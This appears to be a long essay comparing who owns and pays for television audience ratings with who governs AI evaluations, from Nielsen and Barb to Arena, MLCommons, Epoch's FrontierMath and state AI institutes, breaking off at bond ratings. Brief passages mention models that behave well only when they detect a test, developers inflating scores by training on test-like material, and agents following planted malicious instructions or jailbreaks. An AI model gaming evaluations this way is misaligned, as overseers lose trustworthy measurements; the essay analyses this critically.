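# Who should own and govern the measurements used to judge AI systems

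## How ratings and AI evaluations work and why the two are compared

Audience measurement estimates how many people watched or heard a programme, and what kind of people they were. The estimates are called ratings, and broadcasters use them to sell advertising time. When buyers and sellers agree to base prices on one set of ratings, the trade calls that set a currency. AI evaluation is a much younger practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the empirical assessment of AI models and systems to establish their capabilities, safety properties and risks.

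In both audience ratings and AI evaluation, the organisation whose product is measured often pays for the work, supplies the data or has a say in what gets published. Broadcasters, advertisers and governments have argued about this awkward arrangement for almost a century, while AI developers and their evaluators have only just begun to. The older dispute is useful evidence on who should own and govern AI measurement, provided the two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

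### How a rating is made

A ratings company estimates a national audience by recording the viewing of a sample of people, called a panel, and scaling up. Nielsen, the dominant American firm, began measuring television in 1950 with paper diaries, which one member of the household (often the mother) filled in for everybody, according to TheWrap's *How Nielsen Has Built a TV Ratings Monopoly*. An early device, the audimeter, recorded whether a set was on but not who was watching. The people meter records who is watching by having each viewer register as present on a remote control. *Ratings as Politics. Television Audience Measurement and the State* (Bourdon and Méadel, 2015) traces it to Europe around 1984 or 1985. Nielsen switched to it in 1987.

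In Britain, for example, television ratings now come from Barb, a body run jointly by broadcasters, advertisers and agencies. Barb selects households by region, demographics and type of television service so that the panel mirrors the country. A meter on each set samples the sound and converts it into digital fingerprints, which a computer matches each night against a library of programmes to identify what was on. Household members and their guests press personal buttons as they enter and leave the room to record who was watching. Another meter on the home's WiFi router detects streaming on any device. According to Kantar Media, the contractor that delivers the service, the panel recently grew from 5,150 homes to 7,000, or about 16,000 people.

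Even a carefully recruited panel drifts away from the make-up of the population, so the measurer has to weight it. Barb runs a separate survey of about 53,000 household interviews a year, according to Thinkbox, the marketing body for British commercial television. The survey supplies new recruits for the panel and shows where the panel's profile differs from the population's. Suppose people under 35 make up 30% of the population but only 200 of 1,000 panel members. Each young member then counts as 1.5 people, and each of the 800 older ones as 0.875. If 10 young and 24 older members watch a programme, the raw share is 3.4%, but the weighted share is (10 × 1.5 + 24 × 0.875) ÷ 1,000, or 3.6%. The measurer publishes the weighted figure, which is still an estimate with a sampling error.

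Measurers now add data from viewers' devices. Nielsen (2025) combines a panel of 42,000 homes and 100,000 people with records from set-top boxes and smart televisions in 45 million households. Those records cannot show who is in the room, which is why Barb says it keeps a panel. Nielsen infers who is watching with a machine-learning model that assigns ages and other traits to members of the households. In its August 2026 changes, Nielsen (2026) revised that model so that it would not skew towards older residents, made more use of wrist-worn meters that need no button-pressing, and updated its estimates of how many homes have each type of equipment. A rating therefore depends on a series of modelling choices, each of which affects where money goes, and competent statisticians could make several of them differently.

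### From a rating to a price

One rating point is 1% of the target audience in a given market, in the definition that Traffic Safety Marketing, a US government site, provides for people who buy airtime for road-safety campaigns. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *J345 Media Plan Workbook STUDENT MANUAL* takes as its audience the 125,680,000 American adults aged 25 to 54, so that a point is 1,256,800 people. Advertisers pay by the thousand. In the 2025 upfront, the yearly round in which US networks sell much of the coming season's time in advance, a thirty-second prime-time spot on broadcast television cost $43.50 per thousand adult viewers, as Marketing Dive reported. That price covers adults of all ages, so $40 will do as a round figure for illustration:

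price of one point = $40 × (1,256,800 ÷ 1,000) ≈ $50,300

A programme with a rating of 2.0 earns about $100,500 for each spot. If the measurer rates the same audience at 1.8, the spot is worth about $90,500. Over fifty spots, the difference is ten rating points, or roughly half a million dollars.

Who loses that money depends on the contract. Networks guarantee their upfront buyers an audience and run free commercials, known as "make-goods", when the ratings fall short, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Cost-per-Thousand and Cost-per-Point* explains. So an advertiser who has already paid gains from a low rating. EMARKETER's *Digital Video Forecast and Trends Q2 2026* (2026) put US upfront spending for the year at $16.98 billion for prime-time linear television and $17.73 billion for television over the internet. Nielsen's combination of panel and device data was still the main audience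 measure used in those negotiations, according to Communicate Online's *Nielsen highlights ad-supported TV viewing trends ahead of upfront negotiations*.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and outside evaluations

Measurements of AI systems come in three kinds that are easily confused. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Someone runs the model on the tasks and reports how many it got right, or its result on some other stated measure. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks or the questions end up in training data. The firm Artificial Analysis builds its main index of model capability from nine benchmarks, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists fourteen more under "legacy", several of them older versions of current tests. Evaluators can guard against leaked questions by keeping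 a held-out test set secret from developers.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Some leaderboards average several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, for example, weights six evaluations, one of them on a private dataset, and combines them into an index of how well models make decisions. Nielsen also weights its television panel, but it can check the panel against census surveys. The index's weights can't be checked this way because there is no census of what AI users need. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) had to set consumers' needs by hand when they simulated the market for AI models in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

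Other leaderboards, such as Arena (described in Communications of the ACM under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena), use votes. Users compare two models' answers, and the site converts their preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A win over a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than a win over a weak one. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%.

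The third kind is the outside safety evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer look for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. An audit also covers the company's own conduct; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concerns safety and security practices at the leading developers as well as their models. Adan and colleagues consider such work independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time.

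Current practice falls short of this. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in wider access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies and give them access similar to that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot programme, announced in November, appeared much more restrictive than what its chief executive had pledged.

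Customers use evaluation scores to choose between models whose abilities they cannot directly assess. Dave and colleagues compare this to buying what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, whose quality the buyer must take largely on trust. Their simulation also assumes that investors steer capital towards high scorers, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them, and an Illinois statute will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

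These uses require different things of a measurement. Researchers at the Stanford AIMS Lab distinguish a benchmark that serves as a compass from one that serves as a certificate. A developer checking whether this month's model beats last month's needs the models ranked correctly but can tolerate some error in their scores. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the score itself to be accurate, because the model has to fall on one side of a threshold. Ratings nearly always have to get the audience size itself right, since advertisers pay per viewer. Their history is therefore probably more relevant to safety thresholds and legal compliance than to leaderboard rankings.

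### Four roles

Any measurement system of this sort has four roles: the measured party, the measurer, the user who acts on the result, and an overseer who checks the measurer. In American television these are the network, Nielsen, the advertiser and the Media Rating Council (MRC). The MRC is a non-profit, funded by its industry members, that audits ratings services before accrediting them. TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service* reported that in the first half of 2025 the MRC became aware of unusual changes in Nielsen's results, including notable declines in viewing among people aged 25 to 54, and set out what Nielsen had to do to keep its accreditation.

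One organisation can hold more than one role. Networks, for example, use ratings both to choose programmes and to sell advertising time. Governments use ratings too, and Bourdon and Méadel describe some that write audience figures into their rules on media concentration.

In AI the overlap is far greater. A developer that publishes its own benchmark scores is both the measured party and the measurer, and it is also the user when it holds its model to its own release threshold. Bringing in an outside evaluator separates these roles less than one might expect. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how it is interpreted. AI also has almost no overseer. Kalkar and colleagues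 call the bodies that might set standards, accredit evaluators or settle disputes "nascent". *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a first standard for evaluators, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, but disclosure is a weaker safeguard than accreditation that can be revoked.

### What the comparison can bear

Ratings and AI evaluations are compared partly because, in both fields, those being measured have a financial interest in the result. Higher viewing figures generally bring a network more advertising revenue (Front Office Sports, 2026), and a developer has similar reasons to want a high score or a clean safety finding. The results are also hard for buyers to check. An advertiser cannot observe what a million households watch, and a company that buys an AI system rarely has the developer's logs, data and model access needed for a serious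 evaluation.

Both fields also face pressure to adopt a shared number. Bourdon and Méadel date the idea of a "single currency" for television to the 1970s and 1980s, when private channels were about to arrive in Europe and all sides wanted figures that the others would accept. Until then, Britain had rival figures from the BBC and commercial television. Once a common number exists, a party that dislikes it cannot just quote a different one, so it has to change the method, influence the measurer or attack the measurer's reputation. AI has moved only partly towards a common number. In late 2026, developers can still choose among many benchmarks and leaderboards, so the field looks more like British television before it had shared ratings than after.

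The comparison also fails in some respects, and the most serious may be that AI evaluations have no opposing buyer. Advertisers want low ratings, they are organised, and in many countries they sit on the committee that commissions the ratings. Customers waiting for a new AI model have no comparable reason to want a harsh safety finding, and many of the people an unsafe system might hurt are not party to the sale. In a poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed as a result, but poll respondents have no contract and cannot claim a make-good. Any counterweight will have to come from a legislature, a regulator or perhaps an insurer.

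Errors also have different consequences. A wrong rating moves money between companies, which free airtime can largely correct afterwards, but no one can correct a missed danger in an AI system that way. Ratings describe broadcasts that are already over, while AI evaluations are meant to help prevent harm, which they can do only if somebody has the power to act on the findings in time. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

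A safety evaluation is closer to a forecast than an audience rating is, and the system it evaluates keeps changing. Nielsen spent months preparing its clients for the August 2026 revisions, whereas a developer can replace a model within weeks. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to one version of a system in one setting, with a new assessment after every update. This would give evaluators continual work that ratings companies do not have. Some AI systems can also recognise a test. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of outside testing, since a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluator will get a false score. Members of a ratings panel may forget to press their buttons, but a television programme does not change when its audience is being measured.

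## Who owns the measuring body

An owner can usually influence a rating or test score without altering it. Whoever appoints the board, writes the specification, holds the data or test questions, or can dismiss the measurer has usually shaped the result before measurement begins. Different parties can hold these powers. The early American radio cooperatives collapsed largely because the companies whose money they needed had too little control over the service.

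### Private firms

In 1936 Arthur C. Nielsen, whose company audited sales in food and drug shops, bought the audimeter from two professors at MIT. According to Beville (1988), in *Audience Ratings*, Nielsen said ten years later that he had spent about $2 million making it work. The shop audits paid for this. His main rival, C. E. Hooper, rated radio programmes by telephoning homes while they were on the air, and had no other business large enough to cover his losses. Television then skewed Hooper's sample. The first homes to buy sets were mostly the ones he called, those with telephones in large cities, so his figures understated radio listening in the rest of the country. In March 1950 Nielsen bought Hooper's national ratings for a reported $500,000 to $750,000, on terms that kept Hooper's company out of that business for five years and Hooper himself for ten. Buzzard (1990), in *Chains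 of Gold*, points out that national ratings now came from one firm for the first time in a decade. Nielsen had the better instrument, but his audit income and the non-compete terms also helped him gain and keep this position.

Nielsen has since belonged to Dun & Bradstreet, the Dutch publisher VNU, a group of private equity firms and public shareholders. In 2022 a consortium led by Brookfield and an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott took it private for about $16 billion, including debt. The networks and advertisers that rely on the ratings had no vote in these changes of ownership. They can complain about the method, but Nielsen writes the specification and owns the data.

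In principle they can also leave. CIMM's *Funding the Fiesta* (2026), a study commissioned by a coalition of media and advertising companies, estimates that $1.5–2 billion a year is spent on national video currencies and that Nielsen receives 85–90% of it. That leaves $150–300 million for everybody else. The study also estimates that a basic rival needs revenue of $135–140 million a year and a properly competitive one about $250 million. Building its own large panel could add another $150–250 million in costs. *Funding the Fiesta* concludes that the market can support at least two currencies, but on these numbers it can do so comfortably only if a good deal of money moves away from Nielsen.

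Customers have reasons to stay with Nielsen. Its figures are built into planning software, long-run trend data and even some performers' contracts. Measurement contracts often bundle services, and some restrict a customer's freedom to compare the data with a competitor's. In September 2026 Comscore, a rival, announced that it had connected its figures to software that network groups already use. Rijo (2026), in *Network groups gain 2 TV currencies in datafuelX without rebuilding workflows*, observes that this addresses only one of the obstacles to switching. A network that switches still loses comparable history, and may have to pay the new supplier before its Nielsen contract ends.

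In 2021, the MRC suspended Nielsen's national accreditation for nineteen months after Nielsen had undercounted viewing during the pandemic. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body for television sellers, estimated that a separate error in counting viewers in bars and restaurants had cost its members $700 million, a figure that Nielsen neither confirmed nor contested. "We should have been more humble," Nielsen's chief executive told Fortune (2022). Nielsen still kept most of the market, because a network that dropped it would have to give up the number that its buyers use.

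Arena is the nearest thing in AI to a private ratings company. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as an academic project that ran on grants and donated computing. In 2025 its leaders formed a company, then called LMArena, and raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's own investment office. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name. The company decides which models to list, how to turn votes into ratings and how much of the voting data to release. It sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, and some of its investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, own shares in those developers.

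Arena has much less power over its users than Nielsen does, because no sales contract depends on its ratings and developers can cite other benchmarks. A monopoly is therefore less likely. But Arena needs the large developers to keep taking part, which may be why its policy of letting them test unreleased models privately drew so much criticism in 2025.

### The radio cooperatives

Advertisers set up the first regular American ratings service, and they took care to keep broadcasters out of it. In 1930 the pollster Archibald Crossley, with the endorsement of the Association of National Advertisers, began telephoning homes to ask what people had listened to the day before. Two years later he proposed extending the service to networks and stations, and NBC offered $10,000 towards the experimental work, with another $15,000 to follow, but the association refused. In October 1933 a new membership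 corporation, the Cooperative Analysis of Broadcasting (CAB), took over the service and hired Crossley's firm to do the surveys. According to Beville, this kept the advertisers in control and protected the ratings from broadcasters' influence.

The buyers of advertising now had the full powers of an owner. They let NBC and CBS subscribe in 1937 but gave them no seat on the governing board, which the research director of Procter & Gamble chaired. By 1945 the networks were supplying 40% of the money, according to Buzzard, but advertisers and agencies still controlled the board. The board had also rejected Crossley's 1943 plan for a nationally representative survey, which would have cost $384,000 a year. Beville thinks the plan might have saved the service.

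Meanwhile, Hooper was winning subscribers with a cheaper product. In 1944 the CAB adopted his method of calling during the broadcast, but his ratings still came out about 20% higher. Hans Zeisel, a researcher at the agency McCann-Erickson, traced the gap to small differences in procedure. For example, Hooper's interviewers let the telephone ring six times before recording a home as empty, while the CAB's gave up after four. In May 1946 the CAB's members voted to continue and its board agreed, but at least three networks said they would withdraw. Hooper took over the CAB's subscribers that summer.

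Crossley blamed "too many chiefs", and Buzzard also thinks the committee was too slow to compete with a private firm. Beville remarked that Hooper could change course much faster than the CAB. But he was then NBC's director of research, and NBC was one of the networks that pulled out, so his verdict on the committee calls for some caution. Slowness certainly hurt the CAB, but it was still operating with its members' support when the companies that provided much of its funding, and had never controlled it, decided to leave.

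The founders of the Broadcast Measurement Bureau (BMB), which reported how many homes each station reached, gave broadcasters, agencies and advertisers places on one board but did not divide the budget among them in the same way. Advertisers and agency staff told the trade magazine Sponsor that this was partly why the bureau had been so passive after its first report. Subscribers also complained about its accuracy, although 74% of them considered its methods effective in a survey reported by Broadcasting (1950). By the end of the 1940s, some in the industry were trying to control the bureau by refusing to subscribe. Sponsor's editorial *Is BMB Worth Saving?* said the bureau suffered from "committee-itis" but warned that nobody could correct a research organisation's figures by withholding its funding. The broadcasters' association recommended winding the bureau up, and according to Broadcasting,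 its work was due to pass to a successor company in 1950.

Canadian broadcasters set up a very similar body in 1944, and it still exists as Numeris. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *BBM Canada* records that it began with no paid staff, relying on the advertisers' association for administration and the public broadcaster for technical help. Both sides of the market therefore had a stake in it, and it cost little to run. A single case cannot prove that this is why it survived, but it shows that joint ownership was not bound to fail.

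### Barb

Barb's founders tied control much more closely to funding. The BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5, Sky and the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, which represents agencies, guarantee Barb's funding as its underwriters, and all six have seats on its board. The advertisers' association, ISBA, is also represented on the board, although it was not an underwriter when Jarvis and Grono described the arrangement in *JICs, Joint Industry Committees & MOCs, Media Owner Committees* (2024).

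The main difference between Barb and Nielsen is that Barb can replace a contractor that measures badly while broadcasters and advertisers go on trading on Barb ratings. Barb writes the specification and owns the ratings, which it sells at published prices. It hires research companies to recruit the panel, run the meters and process the data, and makes them compete for the work every five or six years, according to Steuer and Zilberbrand (2025) in *Coming Together*. Jarvis and Grono say that the contractors of such bodies do not usually change much from one tender to the next, so the discipline probably comes from the possibility of losing the work.

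The arrangement also appears to be cheap. Steuer and Zilberbrand cite an estimate that measuring all media in Britain costs £60 million a year, or about 0.3% of advertising spending, compared with closer to 2% in the United States. According to the later CIMM study, which covers only currency-grade measurement of television, Americans pay two or three times as much as users elsewhere. This second comparison is narrower and probably fairer, and it still suggests that pooling the cost of one service saves a substantial amount.

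Barb's weakness is the balance of its board. Five of its six underwriters sell advertising or, in the BBC's case, compete for viewers with companies that do. Jarvis and Grono, who advocate joint bodies, would like buyers to hold a majority and chair the main committees, but they concede that sellers generally dominate. They also report that Barb sees no need for periodic independent audits because the research company RSMB continuously monitors its data quality. A joint body can also be slow to respond when viewing habits change, since changing its method may require both a consensus and new contracts.

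### The American committee

The United States had no joint body for television until January 2023, when five network groups set one up with the Video Advertising Bureau and OpenAP, an advertising technology company that several of the networks own. This joint industry committee, usually called the US JIC, has a much smaller job than Barb. It publishes criteria that a measurement service should meet before buyers and sellers base deals on it, and certifies the services that pass, but it does not commission or own ratings. Fear of antitrust law is part of the reason for this limited role. Steuer and Zilberbrand doubt that choosing a single currency would necessarily be illegal, but they think American competitors would be prudent not to try.

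In September 2026 the committee recertified Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp as national currencies for 2026–28 (MediaPost, *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'*, 2026). Nielsen has never sought certification (Rijo, *Explaining currency*, 2026). Earlier in the year, CIMM observed that iSpot seemed to be moving away from currency and towards measuring whether advertisements work, so Nielsen may have fewer than three serious challengers.

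Jarvis and Grono deny that this is a joint industry committee, which they define as a body that delivers one currency for each medium. They would rename the American committee a "Multi-Currency Certification Committee". Their more important objection is to OpenAP, which is owned by networks, sells advertising services and helps to run the committee. According to Steuer and Zilberbrand, the committee replies that OpenAP has neither a board seat nor a vote, and that buyers and sellers have an equal voice in the subcommittees that do the work. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. Jarvis is a consultant who has campaigned for single-currency bodies, and Steuer used to be an executive at VideoAmp, which the committee certifies.

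The membership list supports the critics in one respect. In November 2024 the committee had ten sellers and nine buyers as members, but all nine buyers were agencies, and no advertiser was a member in its own name. The committee also had no full-time staff and relied on its members' unpaid time. EMARKETER's *JIC's measurement audit shows a sector diversifying beyond Nielsen* reported that a working group from agencies and television companies designed and ran the tests for the 2025 audit. Customers who inspect their own suppliers have an interest in accuracy, but they may also want to pass Nielsen's rivals so that the rivals survive and they can bargain with Nielsen. MediaPost's *JIC Issues Updated Measurement Provider Analysis* reported that VideoAmp's answers in the 2025 audit had too little detail for the auditors to fully evaluate parts of its method. VideoAmp kept its certification.

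The committee has had little visible effect on where the money goes, whether or not it is truly joint. CIMM found that neither MRC accreditation nor the committee's certification any longer changes what buyers and sellers do. Unlike Barb, which can take work away from a contractor, the American committee can only take away a certificate, and the company with 85–90% of the market never asked for one. AdExchanger's *How Joint Is The Joint Industry Committee, Really?* predicted in the committee's first year that arguments over its name would not shift the industry from its plan for several currencies, and so far they have not.

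### MLCommons

The closest equivalent to Barb in AI is MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of a 2018 project to compare the speed of machine-learning hardware. Its founding board in 2020 had members from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. Working groups of company engineers and academics write the specifications. For the hardware benchmarks, known as MLPerf, companies run the tests on their own machines, and rival submitters review the results.

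Rivals make good reviewers of hardware results because a flattering score for one company's chip takes sales from the others. Several of MLPerf's members are also large customers. Google and Meta, for example, buy many of Nvidia's chips and have good reason to want accurate measurements of their speed. MLPerf's members therefore have opposing interests, somewhat like those of a television committee, although nobody designed it that way.

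MLCommons published a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It grades chatbots on their answers to prompts in twelve categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps the prompts for official grading secret from developers. Engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia worked on it with academics and people from civil society. Rivalry between members is a weaker protection here. Each developer would be glad to see a competitor graded lower, so together they may well produce a fair ranking, but they all benefit if a good grade is easy to get.

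Television sellers are in the same position, because they compete for shares of the audience but all gain if the measured total goes up. In Germany and Australia, media owners control the ratings without an equal vote for buyers, through what the trade calls a media owner committee. MLCommons looks more like one of these committees than like Barb. A consortium of developers may be good enough for comparing models, but it needs voting members who would suffer from too low a threshold if it is to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

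### Non-profits and FrontierMath

A non-profit evaluator has no shareholders, and its board usually chooses its own successors. METR, which tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks and act autonomously, split off in 2023 from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. It designs its own tests and does not take developers' money for its evaluations. A developer cannot dismiss METR or appoint its directors, but it can refuse to give METR a model before release, which has much the same effect as dismissing METR from pre-release testing.

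Non-profit status also does not show who owns a particular set of test questions. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than sixty mathematicians had helped write its several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark.

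OpenAI had commissioned and owned the core set of 300 problems. Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to about fifty problems, which Epoch would hold back. Some of the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

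No one has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's December test. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had probably used far more computing power and had tested a different selection of problems, and that the released model was not the one tested in December. The damage was that outsiders could no longer tell whether a high score came from an excellent model or a compromised test, because OpenAI owned the questions, even though an independent evaluator had written them.

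Epoch then disclosed OpenAI's rights alongside the benchmark, promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start, and ran its own evaluations instead of relying on developers' scores. OpenAI also funded a harder set of 48 problems, published in 2025, and Epoch kept 20 of them to itself. Anyone can now compare a model's results on the problems OpenAI holds with its results on those OpenAI has never seen, and a large gap would be a warning. This is a sound repair, although with 20 problems only a very large gap would stand out from chance. It also doesn't change who owns the other questions.

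### State institutes

A government can pay for evaluations without selling anything to developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both test models before and after release, largely through voluntary agreements with the companies. Officials choose the tests and hold the confidential ones, while ministers or their American counterparts decide each body's leadership, budget and purpose.

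In 2025 both governments used that last power. In February, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute. It also gave the institute the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes the institute partly an advocate for some of the companies it measures.

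CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that autumn, shows why this matters. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American superiority and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

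Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused CAISI of turning open science into a security scare. The charge has some merit because the choice of questions was lopsided, whatever the quality of the work. The White House had told CAISI beforehand to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and the evaluation measured how often each model repeated such claims but had no matching test for American official claims. The security findings are harder to dismiss. Researchers at Cisco, also an American company, had earlier got an older DeepSeek model to comply with all fifty harmful prompts they tried, and a sceptic in any country can repeat the public tests because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

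Any bias in a state evaluator would mostly affect which models it examines, which questions it asks and how its minister announces the findings. Because developers' payments do not cause these biases, ending the payments would not remove them. Joint work by institutes from several countries might help if they agree on the questions before they see any results.

### One measurement or several

Supporters of Barb and supporters of the American committee disagree about whether a market should have a single measurement. MediaPost's *CIMM Finds Market Can Financially Support Two Ad Currencies* (2026) argued for a "genuine JIC" that would choose the best supplier through competition. American networks, after their experience with Nielsen, mostly want several currencies at once.

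A single measurement is cheaper and makes results comparable. But it gives its owner a monopoly, unless a body like Barb can put the work out to tender, and it gives every measured party the same target. The second problem is worse in AI than in broadcasting. A broadcaster can schedule its best programmes for a ratings period, but it still has to attract viewers. An AI developer can raise a model's score by training it on material that closely resembles the test, without making the model much better at anything else.

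When several services measure the same thing, each party can look for the measurement that suits it. Steve Sternberg, a television analyst, wrote in a comment on MediaPost's article that sellers will not want another national currency unless it gives them higher ratings than Nielsen. Choosing measurements this way does harm even when every measurer is honest. Suppose three services produce unbiased estimates of the same audience, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. A seller who always picks the highest estimate gets a figure that is on average 0.85 standard deviations, or about 4.2%, too high. If buyer and seller agree in advance to average all three, the bias disappears and the standard deviation of the error falls to 5 ÷ √3, or about 2.9%. The harm therefore comes less from having several measurers than from letting parties choose among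 them after seeing the results.

In television, buyers limit that freedom. CIMM found that when a new currency reports a larger audience, agencies try to lower the price per thousand viewers so that they spend the same amount. When they succeed, the seller gains little from the larger count. Some evidence also suggests that measured parties do not always choose the measurement that flatters them most. Beville recalls that radio networks gave Hooper early support although his ratings for most programmes were then lower than the CAB's. They did so partly because their researchers thought his method more accurate, and partly because the CAB did not let them use its figures in public.

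Competition between measurers also creates problems for buyers. Steuer and Zilberbrand say that in countries with several measurers, different kinds of media often use different ones, so an advertiser can't add up its audience across media. Advanced Television's *Study* (2026) describes large American advertisers struggling to reconcile competing "versions of the truth". Nielsen, which would gain from a return to one version, was among the study's sponsors.

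AI is more exposed to this problem than television. A new benchmark costs far less than the $110 million a year that CIMM thinks a basic television currency needs, so there will probably always be plenty of benchmarks. No buyer adjusts the price of a model when its developer quotes the most favourable one. This may be tolerable for product comparisons, since customers can try the models themselves. Customers can't check a safety evaluation this way, and the case for having several evaluators holds only if someone other than the developer chooses them and decides, before any results arrive, how to combine their findings.

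| Form | Who appoints the board | Who writes the specification | Who owns the data or questions | Who can dismiss the measurer | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm (Nielsen, Arena) | Shareholders | The firm | The firm | Each customer, by leaving | Leaving costs too much (Nielsen), or the firm needs the parties it ranks (Arena) |
| Buyers' cooperative (CAB) | Advertisers and agencies | The board | The cooperative | The board | Networks supplied much of the money without control, and left |
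| Joint currency body (Barb) | Broadcasters, with agency and advertiser bodies | The joint body | The joint body | The joint body, at each tender | Sellers outnumber buyers, and changes need consensus |
| Certifying committee (US JIC) | Member companies | The committee sets criteria; each measurer designs its own method | Each measurer | Each customer; the committee can only withdraw a certificate | The dominant firm does not take part |
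| Industry consortium (MLCommons) | Member companies, mostly technology firms | Working groups of members and academics | The consortium | The consortium | Developers share an interest in an easy standard |
| Non-profit (METR, Epoch AI) | Usually the existing board | The evaluator, sometimes under a funder's contract | The evaluator, unless a contract gives them away | Funders can stop paying; developers can refuse access | A measured party can own the questions, as with FrontierMath |
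| State institute (AI Security Institute, CAISI) | No separate board; the government chooses the leadership | Officials, within the government's priorities | The state, for its private tests | The government | National or party interests affect what it tests and how it reports |

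## Who pays, and what payment does to the results

An organization being evaluated rarely needs to bribe its evaluator, because it can offer another contract next year. The prospect of more work can make the evaluator lenient even when the current fee is already settled. A short calculation shows when this incentive is strong enough to do so.

### When leniency pays

Imagine an evaluator that cares only about money and has found a problem in a developer's new model. It could play the problem down. Doing so pays if

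F × d > q × L

Here F is the fee for the developer's next contract, and d is how much a lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of winning it. q is the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and L is the value of the business the evaluator would then lose.

As an invented example, if the fee is $2 million and a lenient report raises the chance of another contract by 30 percentage points, the expected gain from leniency is $0.6 million. If the chance of exposure is 5% and the loss would be $10 million, the expected cost is $0.5 million. The evaluator therefore gains $0.1 million on average by being lenient, but would lose money on average if the chance of exposure rose above 6% or the loss rose above $12 million.

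If someone else assigns the next contract without asking whether the developer was happy with the last report, leniency no longer improves the evaluator's chances. Then d is zero and the evaluator gains nothing from leniency, while its expected cost is still $0.5 million. This is true even if the developer still pays the same $2 million. In this model, the incentive to be lenient comes from the developer's power to choose its evaluator, and payment matters mostly because whoever pays usually gets to choose.

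An evaluator can have much more money at stake than the fee for one evaluation. Suppose it also sells the developer $8 million of advice on top of the $2 million evaluation, and a harsh report would put both contracts at the same risk. The expected gain from leniency is then 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic started an evaluation practice with Accenture, a consultancy that also has a business group for helping large companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture therefore has more to lose than an evaluation fee, however scrupulous its evaluation team is.

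The restraining side of the inequality is probably weak in AI. Exposing a lenient evaluation usually means repeating it, which takes access that outsiders seldom have, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A small firm also can't lose more than it is worth, so L is low for a new evaluator with little reputation. But the inequality leaves out professional pride, and many evaluators would rather lose a client than soften a finding. The best evidence on whether measurers give in to this pressure comes from outside AI.

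### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy these grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

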